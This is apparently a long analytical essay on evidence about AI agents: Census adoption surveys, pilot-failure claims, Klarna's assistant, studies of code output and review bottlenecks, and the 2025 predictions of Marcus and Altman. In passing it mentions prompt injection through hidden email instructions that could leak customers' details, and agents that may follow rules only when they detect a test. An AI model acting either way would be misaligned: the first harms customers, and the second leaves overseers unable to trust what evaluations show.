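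A sceptic who infers low ability from low adoption has to assume that firms that would benefit from agents have had time to find out and are free to adopt them. Differences between firms show that adoption depends on more than ability. In autumn 2026, 40.7 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). Both groups can buy largely the same models, but a large firm has more departments and counts as a user if any one of them uses AI.

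When procurement is slow, adoption figures reflect what agents could do in the past. If a bank takes a year to approve new software, the agents it uses today are ones it judged a year ago, and a much better agent released last month will not appear in its figures for some time.

Liability, regulation and limits on data access can also prevent organizations from using a capable agent. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company cannot use an agent that requires it to do so, even if the agent reads records well. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, five of the 20 teams reported that connecting agents to older systems with their own security and compliance rules had limited what the agents could do or where the firm could deploy them.

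Some of these barriers reflect real weaknesses in the agents. A bank's lawyers might block an agent because instructions hidden in an email could trick it into revealing customers' details. Low adoption is therefore some evidence that agents lack ability when firms have tried them and can explain what went wrong, but very little evidence when firms have never tried them.

### How the question sets the number

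Both arguments also need a figure for how many firms use agents, but the best-known American figure counts firms that use AI, not just agents. In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes at first and about 10 per cent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18 per cent.

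A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November, because the wording of the question had changed. Joining the two series would make this change of wording look like a change in the economy. By Allen's figures, the old series rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to about 9.6 per cent, and the new one began at 17.3 per cent in mid-November. A chart that joined them would show a rise of 7.7 points in two months, about twice the rise over the previous year.

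No single correction removes the jump, because the new wording affected industries differently, raising the measured rate by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing. A safer method is to measure growth within each series. Adoption grew about 2.6-fold under the old question and 1.4-fold under the new one up to early October 2026. Multiplying these gives about 3.7-fold growth since 2023, assuming the two measures would have grown at the same rate. Dividing the latest figure by the first, which includes the jump, gives 6.6-fold growth.

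The figure in the new series has kept rising. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put it between 17 and 20 per cent from December to May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, put it at about 22 per cent in July and 24.6 per cent for the two weeks to 4 October.

The wording changed again when an executive order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first results with the new term, the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent, while "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, as IBTimes UK reports in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among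 firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. The latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0 per cent of all firms.

Sceptics can misuse the series too. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", after the rate among the largest firms fell from about 14 to 12 per cent. Willison finds that the rate for the same size group, measured with the broader question, rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to around 40 per cent in October.

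### Counting firms or counting workers

Even when the survey question is worded the same way, the adoption rate depends on what researchers count. A town might have nine shops that employ ten people each and a factory that employs 910. If only the factory uses AI, and 300 of its workers use it themselves, then 10 per cent of the town's firms and 30 per cent of its workers use AI, while 91 per cent of its workers have an employer that uses it.

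Surveys from late 2025 differ in the same way:

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function (Census) | 18% |
| The same answers, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who used generative AI at work | 41% |
| Share of workers whose firm used AI, according to executives | 78% |

Allen thinks the surveys differ mainly because they sample and count different things. The second row, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Weighting the Census answers by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18 and 78 per cent. The rest must come from other differences between the surveys, such as who answered, the wording of the questions, and how much use people thought worth reporting.

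The Census figures are uncertain because only about 10 per cent of the businesses that received the detailed questions on AI responded, though that still gave Bonney and colleagues about 117,000 responses. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, the true adoption rate is lower than reported.

### From using AI to using agents

None of the surveys in the table measures the use of agents. A firm counts as an AI user in the Census figures if it has a voice-recognition system or if someone in marketing drafts text with a chatbot. Most firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85 per cent report that they use it for writing or editing, the most common task.

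The Goldman Sachs survey does include a question about agents. It covered 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent used AI. The Census rate for all firms in the same month was about 23 per cent, so these owners are far from typical. Even among them, only 18 per cent used agentic AI. If that is a share of AI users, as the survey's figure for chatbots is, it equals about 15 per cent of all the owners surveyed.

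The Census figure doesn't show that a quarter of firms have found agents useful, because many of the firms in that quarter have never tried one. Nor does it show that the other three-quarters have rejected agents, since a firm that doesn't use AI may never have tried one either.

### Large firms and AI developers

In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey asked firms directly about agents. It found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profit remained at 37 per cent.

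AI developers report much more intensive use. Google says that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

These figures are compatible. McKinsey's 40 per cent counts firms even if they give agents only a few tasks, and it doesn't measure how well the agents do them. The 37 per cent doesn't measure the size of the effect, and it misses gains too small or too recent for a firm to find in its accounts. It also covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many of the firms scaling agents have profited from them.

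The developers' figures cover only the code itself. People may still decide what to build, describe it, review the result and correct it. The figures also do not separate code written by agents working through whole tasks from code written by tools that complete a line as a programmer types. AI may also write longer code than people do. If it uses twice as many lines for the same function, an AI that writes 80 per cent of the lines writes about 67 per cent of the functions.

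A high AI share of code does not show that people are writing less of it. If the eightfold rise in code merged per day at Anthropic covers the same code as the 80 per cent AI share, and people wrote the other 20 per cent, they were writing about 1.6 times as much as before.

The developers' figures are still strong evidence against the claim that AI cannot write code professional programmers will accept. Unlike a benchmark patch, merged code has passed whatever review the company requires. But both companies sell AI models and set their own standards for merging, and their engineers have unusually good access to the tools. Their experience indicates what is possible in favourable conditions, while McKinsey's respondents work in conditions closer to those at most firms.

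### Why most deployed agents take few steps

*Measuring Agents in Production* examines what firms let agents do, and reports that 68 per cent of deployed agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 47 per cent run fewer than five. The 68 per cent figure comes from the 60 practitioners who answered this question about a system in production or a pilot, though people sometimes attribute it to all 306 in the survey. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so it describes agents built on models that are now more than a year old.

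In most cases the developers set the ten-step limit themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many steps the agents could complete before going wrong. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had laid out the sequence of work in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks coverage first, then medical necessity, then risks. It completes each part on its own but cannot change the order.

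Firms' reasons for limiting agents are more informative than the limits themselves. Practitioners ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top challenge, and interviewees reported more errors as tasks became more complex. The researchers conclude that firms deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Firms would have much less reason to do this if agents never made mistakes, so the short runs are some evidence of limited ability.

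The harm a mistake can do and the difficulty of catching it also matter. The only team among the 20 that let its agent explore freely did so in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems, and ran rigorous automatic checks on the results. Code suits this arrangement because a program can be compiled and tested within minutes, whereas a wrong insurance decision may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the insurer loses money. Two firms could therefore use the same model and sensibly choose very different limits.

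The 68 per cent reflects both limited ability and prudent design, and the survey cannot separate the two. Researchers could do so by giving the same agent a longer limit in a sandbox and recording how often it succeeds. If it often succeeds, the original limit was mainly a precaution.

The number of steps is only a rough measure of independence, since one step might look up a phone number and another might run a program that takes an hour. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating every human intervention as evidence that a system is not an agent. They also point out that a product's availability shows that someone deployed it, not that it is reliable. The systems in *Measuring Agents in Production* may not be typical of deployed agents, since the survey probably drew too heavily on the researchers' professional networks.

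### "95 per cent of pilots fail"

The most quoted figure on failure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, an initiative that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. News coverage turned it into the claim that 95 per cent of corporate AI pilots fail. The report's own breakdown shows something different:

| Share of organisations that | Task-specific AI tools | General chatbots |
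|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 60% | 80% |
| Ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Implemented them successfully | 5% | 40% |

The 95 per cent includes the 40 per cent of organisations that had not investigated a task-specific tool and another 40 per cent that had investigated one without running a pilot. Of the 20 per cent that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so 75 per cent of pilots failed, compared with 20 per cent for general chatbots. The report's summary encourages the misreading that 95 per cent of pilots failed, because it says that 5 per cent of integrated pilots are producing millions in value.

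The report also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a little time would count as a failure. It drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects, and it calls its figures only directionally accurate. It recommends AI that remembers and learns from its users, connected through the kind of agent network that NANDA develops, so its sponsors had an interest in finding that existing tools fell short.

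A pilot failure rate of 75 per cent would still be bad news for anyone selling these tools. But it covers corporate projects in the first half of 2025, many of which did not involve agents. A project can also fail because nobody connected the tool to the firm's data or changed how people worked. Without a failure rate for ordinary software pilots at the same firms, it is hard to say how many of the failures were due to the AI.

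### Klarna's customer-service agent

Both sides cite the Swedish payments company Klarna. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, that customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and that they came back with the same problem 25 per cent less often.

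In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again so customers could always speak to a human. He said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept its AI assistant, though many people took his comments as proof that it had failed. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff.

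Klarna's announcements are good evidence that an agent can handle a large volume of routine enquiries, though the company produced all the figures itself and was preparing to sell shares to the public. They are weaker evidence that an agent can replace a customer-service department. If two-thirds of chats are simple ones that take a person five minutes, and the rest take 20, an agent that handles all the simple chats and none of the others does only a third of the work. Average satisfaction could also stay level while the customers with the hardest problems fared worse.

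The return to human staff shows that Klarna's managers no longer wanted to rely so heavily on the agent, but not how often the agent failed or whether it had become worse at the chats it could already handle.

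## What happened to output in firms that adopted agents

In a study of 718 software firms, Chen and Stratton find that firms wrote much more code after adopting agents but did not complete significantly more work. The study compares firms' output before and after adoption with output over the same months in firms that had not yet adopted agents. Economists use this method to estimate what adopters would have produced without agents, which records of who uses them don't show.

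### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose some firms adopt agents in July, and their output rises from 100 features a month in the first half of the year to 115 in the second. A busy season or better management could have caused some of that rise. Over the same months, output rises from 90 to 100 at other firms that don't adopt agents until the following year.

| | January to June | July to December | Change |
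|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted in July | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| Firms that had not yet adopted | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| Estimated effect of agents | | | +5 |

*Difference-in-differences* subtracts one change from the other:

(115 − 100) − (100 − 90) = 5

The two groups can start at different levels of output, because the method compares only the changes. But it assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without agents.

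The timing of adoption can violate this assumption. If the July firms bought agents just after raising money and hiring engineers, their output might have risen by 15 anyway, and the true effect would be zero. If they bought agents because they were losing staff, their output might have fallen by 5 without them, and the effect would be 20. Researchers can compare the groups' output before adoption to find long-standing differences in growth, but this won't reveal a hiring spree that starts in the month of adoption.

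Researchers also need the right adoption date. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies the method to open-source projects, using a data set of agents' pull requests that begins in December 2024. Most of the tools had come out earlier that year, so the paper searches back to January 2024 for each project's first pull request from an agent. Suppose a project's monthly output rises from 100 to 120 when it adopts an agent, but researchers date the adoption three months late. Three of the six months before that date then already include the agent, so the average for those six months is 110 and the measured gain is 10 instead of 20.

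### A control group that removes an apparent effect

Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 code bases before and after they started working with agents. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews by a control group of 228 developers in code bases with no agent activity changed in the same way, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

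Pull request descriptions became 76.8 per cent longer, one large change that did seem to come from agents. Testing also improved a little. Awan takes this as a sign that developers are documenting and testing more, though the agents may have written many of the longer descriptions.

Developers can use AI without leaving any public trace. If many of the 228 in the control group did so, AI might have made both groups more permissive, and comparing them would have cancelled out a real effect.

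### What Chen and Stratton found

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, gave Chen and Stratton records of about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. The records cover about 700,000 workers and link their code to their firms' project plans, their calendars and their use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to make sure it revealed no confidential data.

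The study separates agents from assistants, which only suggest code as a person works. It measures code in three ways, including *commits* (saved sets of changes). It measures finished work with Jira, a project-planning program in which an *issue* is any planned piece of work and an *epic* is a whole feature or project. Teams resolve an issue once the code is in live use.

| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
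|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Issues and epics resolved | No significant change | No significant change |

These figures measure the effect of a firm adopting agents, so they average over developers who use agents all day and those who never use them. If half of a firm's developers used agents and wrote 60 per cent more code, the firm's total would rise by 30 per cent.

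A count of issues would miss growth in output if each issue had become larger. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change, so issues probably did not become larger, although the predictions could miss extra care that a developer took over an issue of ordinary size.

Chen and Stratton base their case for parallel trends on how firms buy software. A firm usually has to gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot, and the time this takes varies widely. They argue that this variation plausibly has little to do with how fast a firm was going to grow. That seems reasonable, since a slow legal department is weak evidence about demand for the firm's products. Fast-growing firms might still push approval through sooner, but this would make agents look more productive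 than they are, so it can't explain why completed work did not rise significantly.

### Why "not significant" is not "zero"

The best estimates for issues and epics are slightly above zero. For agents, the confidence interval includes zero and excludes increases above 12 per cent. If the interval is symmetrical, the best estimate is at most 6 per cent, and the lower end is between −12 per cent and zero.

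The study does not rule out a 12 per cent gain in finished work, which a firm with 100 engineers might otherwise expect from hiring 12 more. It does rule out the gain of 23 or 30 per cent that would have followed if completed work had kept pace with pull requests or lines of code. The study is therefore good evidence that output rose much less than code, but not that agents had no effect on output.

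Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on firms' total employment or on the number of engineers. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in total employment, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with firms having lost one engineer in eight.

### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. They measured six outcomes, from lines of code to published software, for each of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

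| Outcome | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, so the apparent gain in output depends on which is counted. Even a 30 per cent rise in releases is a large gain if the new releases are as useful as the old ones.

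The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because a non-adopter from the same year might have been using AI privately, a problem that could affect Awan's control group. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the researchers required each comparison developer to have opened a pull request on the matching date. They ran the same analysis on two coding tools that do not use AI and found very small effects, which suggests that neither busy periods nor general changes between the two years explain much of the result.

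The 180 and 30 per cent figures describe different groups of developers, which makes the drop between them hard to interpret. The researchers could measure the change in releases only for developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, that left 7,335 developers, compared with 57,377 in the analysis of commits. Gains in commits were smaller among more active developers, and people who often publish releases are probably more active than average, so some of the drop may come from the change in sample. The restriction also excludes anyone who published software for the first time because AI made it possible.

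The percentages average each developer's own change, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55 per cent, but together they make only 11 per cent more commits. This is one reason the gains look so much larger than those Chen and Stratton found for whole firms.

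Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly in Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four, judging by ratings and downloads. A growing share of new apps do not reach even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Total use is also hard to raise because people have limited time for apps. When a better app replaces a worse one, users gain but total use can stay the same.

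Figures from CircleCI, which runs automatic tests on companies' code, also show either a large rise or a small fall in activity, depending on what one counts. The publisher O'Reilly reports that CircleCI analysed 28 million test runs and found that activity had risen by 59 per cent. But the median team's activity fell by 7 per cent on the *main branch*, the version of the code that developers merge finished changes into. These figures have no control group, so they don't show what agents caused.

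Pull requests are a particularly weak measure when managers set targets for them, because developers then have a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Resolved issues are harder to inflate, though a team can also write smaller issues. The value of a firm's finished software would be the best evidence of whether the firm has gained, but none of these studies measures it directly.

### The review bottleneck

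Both research teams think the gains shrink because people still have to review and integrate what AI writes. After firms adopted agents, the average time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49 per cent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days (Hale, 2026, *AI agents are great at writing new code*). The share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and reviewers left 35 per cent more comments per pull request, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The share of employees who review code rose by 14 per cent.

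AI has taken over little of the code review so far. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the firms used some form of AI review by March 2026, but agents took part in only 10.8 per cent of pull requests and wrote about 23 per cent of the review comments. Some of the increase in comments may have come from AI reviewers, although a person still has to read those comments.

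Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. How much of a gain gets through depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra effort. At one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of effort. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which gives this formula:

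gain at the next stage = [*θ* × *A*^(−3) + (1 − *θ*)]^(−1/3)

*A* is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and *θ* is how strongly the next stage depends on it. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by about 26 per cent, which is roughly the maximum for any amount of code. An agent that can write any amount of code would therefore increase the output of finished software only modestly if people did the same amount of reviewing.

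The researchers derived the 0.25 estimate from the way the gains shrink, so it is not independent evidence that people are the bottleneck. The gains would shrink in much the same way if a lot of the extra code were worthless. The formula also holds human effort fixed, but the firms Chen and Stratton studied moved people into reviewing.

A longer wait for review doesn't necessarily reduce output. If a firm merged 23 per cent more pull requests, each three and a half days later than before, it would still merge more every month once the initial delay had passed. Review holds back output only if reviewers can't keep up with the extra code, or if reviewing takes time that developers would otherwise spend finishing features.

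### Whether the agents or the firms are responsible

Slow review could result from too few reviewers or from code that needs too much correction. There are also explanations that have little to do with review:

| Explanation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The code is good enough, but the firm has too few people to review it | The organisation |
| The code needs more correction than human code | The agent's ability |
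| Firms give agents less important tasks | The organisation, unless agents fail at important ones |
| Firms have not had agents for long enough | Neither, so far |

The rise in requests for changes is some evidence of low-quality code. A shortage of reviewers would make pull requests wait longer, but overloaded reviewers would more likely let problems through than request more changes. Low quality would also fit METR's finding that maintainers would reject many agent-written patches that pass the tests. But reviewers may be stricter when they know that an agent wrote the code. Developers may also be submitting agents' work without reading it first, which would make them partly responsible for the low quality.

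Quality also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working in the same code bases, and follows each merged change for 90 days. It finds larger differences between agents than between agents and people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. A firm with slow reviews might therefore speed them up by changing agents.

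An agent's ability is hard to separate from a firm's organisation, because the number of reviewers the firm needs depends on how good the agent is. If a reviewer can check two of an agent's pull requests an hour, a firm that receives 80 a day needs 40 hours of reviewing a day. With an agent whose work is clear enough to check four an hour, it needs 20, so reviewers who couldn't keep up with the first agent could have time to spare.

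Jellyfish suggests that many firms cautiously give agents bug backlogs and maintenance instead of important features for customers. This could explain why firms did not complete more epics, but it does not explain the result on issues well, because a fixed bug normally counts as a resolved issue. Such caution, like the step limits on many deployed agents, may also reflect weaknesses in the agents.

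Developers could also be spending the time they save on more thorough testing or on cleaning up old code. Jellyfish reports that pull requests written with AI contain 18 per cent more code on average, some of which could be tests or documentation. Such work may be valuable even though it adds no features. As with METR's measures of speed and value, a count of finished tasks can miss part of what people gain. Jellyfish offers these explanations as possibilities and has not tested them. It also sells tools for measuring engineering work, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that firms are measuring the wrong things.

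It may also be too early to see an effect on output. Infobae reports that many of the firms are still working out how and when to use agents. Chen and Stratton think the bottleneck could shrink if agents' code improves enough to need less review, but their data do not yet show this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues expect something similar.

More time may not settle the question, because 95 per cent of the 718 firms had adopted agents by March 2026, leaving only about 36 as a comparison group. If output does rise in firms' second or third year with agents, it will also be hard to tell how much of the rise came from experience and how much from better models.

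## Choosing evidence that can settle a claim

Chen and Stratton's study of firms is good evidence about output, but it can't show whether an agent can fix a particular bug. For each of the five questions about ability, one kind of evidence gives the most direct answer, and each kind tends to produce its own kind of error.

| Question | Most direct evidence | Usual error | Direction of the error | Correction |
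|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent ever do the task? | A documented success that outsiders can check | Presenters leave out human help or pick an unusually suitable task | Too high | Publish the logs and the result, and list every intervention |
| How often does it succeed? | A benchmark with several runs per task | The tasks are tidy, and developers train models on similar ones | Too high | Draw new, private tasks at random from the actual work |
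| Would the person responsible accept the output? | Blind review by that person | The agent gets one attempt and no comments | Too low | Let the agent revise, and have the same reviewers judge human work |
| Do people get more done? | A field trial | People withhold themselves, or the tasks that AI speeds up most | Too low | Fix the list of tasks in advance and record who refuses |
| Do organisations use it and gain? | Usage records, and a comparison with similar firms | Light use counts as adoption, and growing firms adopt first | Too high | Count the tasks agents complete, and measure finished work |

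These directions are only tendencies. For example, faulty tests can make a benchmark score too low, and a trial can overstate the time saved if programmers are out of practice at coding by hand.

A result is especially convincing when the usual bias would have pushed it the other way. If a trial that had lost its keenest AI users still found that AI halved the time for a task, the saving for programmers in general would probably be at least as large. Similarly, a low benchmark score is stronger evidence of a model's limits when the tasks resemble its training than when it has had no chance to practise for them.

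### What a success or a failure can refute

One verified success refutes the claim that agents can never do a task, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they usually fail or that using them loses money. The port of Bun succeeded and cost about $165,000, but nobody can tell from one port how many others would succeed or whether the average one would be worth the price.

An agent that completes a task has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested, so Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the test before it built the iPhone app. This reasoning doesn't apply to good behaviour, because an agent might follow the rules only when it detects a test.

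A short run of failures can refute the claim that an agent usually succeeds. If an agent fails ten independent attempts at similar tasks, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 26 per cent. But no number of failures can prove that the agent never succeeds. Even after 299 failures in a row, its success rate could still be about 1 per cent.

An agent's successes and failures can't settle whether it is profitable, because that also depends on the cost of checking its work and the value of the result.

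A failure is good evidence of inability only if the agent had a fair chance to succeed. Suppose an agent that can do a task still fails 70 per cent of the time in a badly built harness, while one that can't do it always fails. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. If a good harness and an adequate budget reduce the capable agent's failure rate to 10 per cent, the ratio rises to 10.

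METR's 2025 test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 open-source tasks shows what a fair setup involves. METR built and tested a working environment for each task, so the agent did not have to install the project's software. METR also read every issue to make sure it required no private knowledge, and spent a few hours improving the instructions. It threw out runs in which the agent had found the original human fix on GitHub, because success in those runs would not be fair evidence of the agent's ability.

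None of the 15 patches METR read was ready to merge. This is fair evidence about one attempt by this model in a basic harness. METR does not treat the result as the limit of what the model could do, because it did not try specialised tools or run many attempts in parallel.

### What to fix before looking

People who choose the terms of a test after seeing the results can usually find terms that suit them. A firm that wants to know whether "agents can fix our bugs" should therefore settle eight things in advance:

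- **System and date:** the exact model version, and the month of the test.
- **Harness:** the one the firm's programmers would actually use.
- **Budget:** for example, $20 and two hours per bug.
- **Human help:** a written description of the bug and access to the code, but no hints.
- **Judge:** the maintainer of that code, who does not know which patches came from the agent.
- **Threshold:** the maintainer merges at least 70 per cent of the patches after no more than one round of comments.
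- **Human baseline:** the merge rate for patches that the firm's programmers wrote for similar bugs under the same rules.
- **Sampling:** 100 bugs drawn at random from everything that users reported last quarter.

If the maintainer merges 70 of the 100 patches, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The firm should also decide beforehand what to do about a result close to the threshold. The human baseline might matter more than the threshold, because an agent that falls short of 70 per cent could still do as well as the staff.

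Claims about what AI agents can do often name the model but not the harness. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argues that much of the improvement in AI's practical abilities between April and December 2025 came from harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for not testing them. The argument relies on what software engineers noticed in their own work, so a controlled comparison could still prove it wrong. But if it is even partly right, whether a claim about a model is true can depend on which harness was used.

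### Two predictions from January 2025

Public predictions about agents rarely specify any of these terms. Two of the best-known predictions, one from a sceptic and one from an enthusiast, date from the first week of 2025.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted with "high confidence" that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in "very narrow use ...". He dates the prediction to 1 January 2025 in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*.

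OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in his January essay *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, and that these agents might "materially change the output of companies".

The predictions are compatible, because an agent that often fails can still raise a firm's output if its successes are valuable and its failures are easy to spot.

#### Evidence about reliability in 2025

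Testing Marcus's prediction requires evidence of how often agents succeed on a wide range of ordinary tasks, preferably over repeated runs. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to an acceptable standard. In December METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and 80 per cent of the time on those that take a person 27 minutes.

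Longer observation supports the same conclusion. In the AI Village, running since April 2025, several agents with their own computers pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly made things up, misjudged their own abilities and got stuck in unproductive loops, though agents from late 2025 did notably better.

Marcus's own evidence is more mixed. With five months of 2025 left, he cited a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which agents failed about 70 per cent of some tasks. He also cited complaints from users, including an AI enthusiast who could not find a use for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Complaints collected by a sceptic have the same weakness as a presenter's best clips, because readers do not know how many satisfied users the sceptic left out.

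Programming is the hardest case to reconcile with his prediction. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, agrees that agents fell short of the hype, and describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu. But he treats coding as an exception, saying that no other kind of work got an equivalent of Claude Code or Codex. Software engineering is a large profession, so it is hard to describe as a "very narrow" use case.

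#### Evidence about companies' output in 2025

Testing Altman's prediction requires comparing what companies produced with agents to what they would have produced without them. Chen and Stratton come closest to making that comparison. They found that firms wrote much more code after adopting agents, but found no significant rise in finished work and could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Their records run to March 2026, so they include three months that Altman's prediction did not cover.

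A 2025 report from DORA, a research programme on software teams, also found a gap between how people felt and what their teams' records showed. According to *Vibe Coding*, most respondents felt that AI had boosted their work, while records from the software analytics company Faros AI showed a steep rise in the time developers spent on code review.

Klarna is the best single example supporting Altman's prediction. But the company had already said in February 2024 that its customer-service assistant did the work of hundreds of staff. If that assistant counts as an agent, the first agents had joined the workforce almost a year before Altman predicted that they might.

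#### Which words leave the verdict open

Both predictions contain words that allow an easy reading and a demanding one.

| Words | Easy reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: "far from reliable" | People need to check agents' work. True in 2025. | Agents fail at most ordinary tasks. True of freelance projects, doubtful for short coding tasks. |
| Marcus: "very narrow use cases" | All of programming can be an exception. The prediction then survives the success of coding agents. | Only single, fixed procedures can be exceptions. Coding agents then count against him. |
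| Altman: "join the workforce" | Some firm gives an agent work that it would have paid a person to do. True, and probably true before 2025. | Agents hold down whole jobs at many firms. No good evidence that this happened. |
| Altman: "materially change the output" | Companies write much more code. True. | Companies finish clearly more work. Not shown. |

"Reliable" is especially open to interpretation. In another post, Marcus writes that agents need common sense, sound reasoning and enough understanding of other minds to infer what a user intends. By that standard, an agent could do its job well for years and still not count as reliable.

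Altman's "may" makes his prediction even harder to test because it doesn't specify a probability. A year without any such agents would have been unsurprising if he meant a 20 per cent chance, but would have counted heavily against his forecast if he meant 80 per cent. In a February essay, he imagined a future software agent as a junior colleague who could handle tasks of up to a couple of days with plenty of supervision. This suggests that an agent could "join the workforce" without being independent, but he did not say when such an agent would arrive.

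Suppose a referee had written definitions for both men in January 2025, to be applied only to events that year. An agent would count as reliable if it completed 95 per cent of ordinary office or programming requests without anyone having to correct its work. Agents would count as having materially changed companies' output if firms that used them finished 10 per cent more work than similar firms that didn't.

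By these definitions Marcus was right. None of the evidence from 2025 shows agents close to 95 per cent across ordinary work. Altman's prediction is unconfirmed, because the best study found no significant gain but could not rule out a gain of 10 per cent. Marcus's prediction was also easier to get right, since he expected a known weakness to last another year, while Altman predicted something new.

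In his own assessment of 2025, Marcus wrote that agents "didn't turn out to be reliable" and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Altman wrote in June 2025 that agents that could do "real cognitive work" had arrived that year. This claim about what agents can do is easier to satisfy than his January claim about what companies produce.

#### Evidence from 2026

Later results cannot confirm or refute a prediction about 2025. By February 2026 Claude Code was writing about 4 per cent of the commits on GitHub, according to METR, and by November the best score on the Remote Labor Index had reached 41.3 per cent. Altman's prediction might have looked better if he had made it for 2026.

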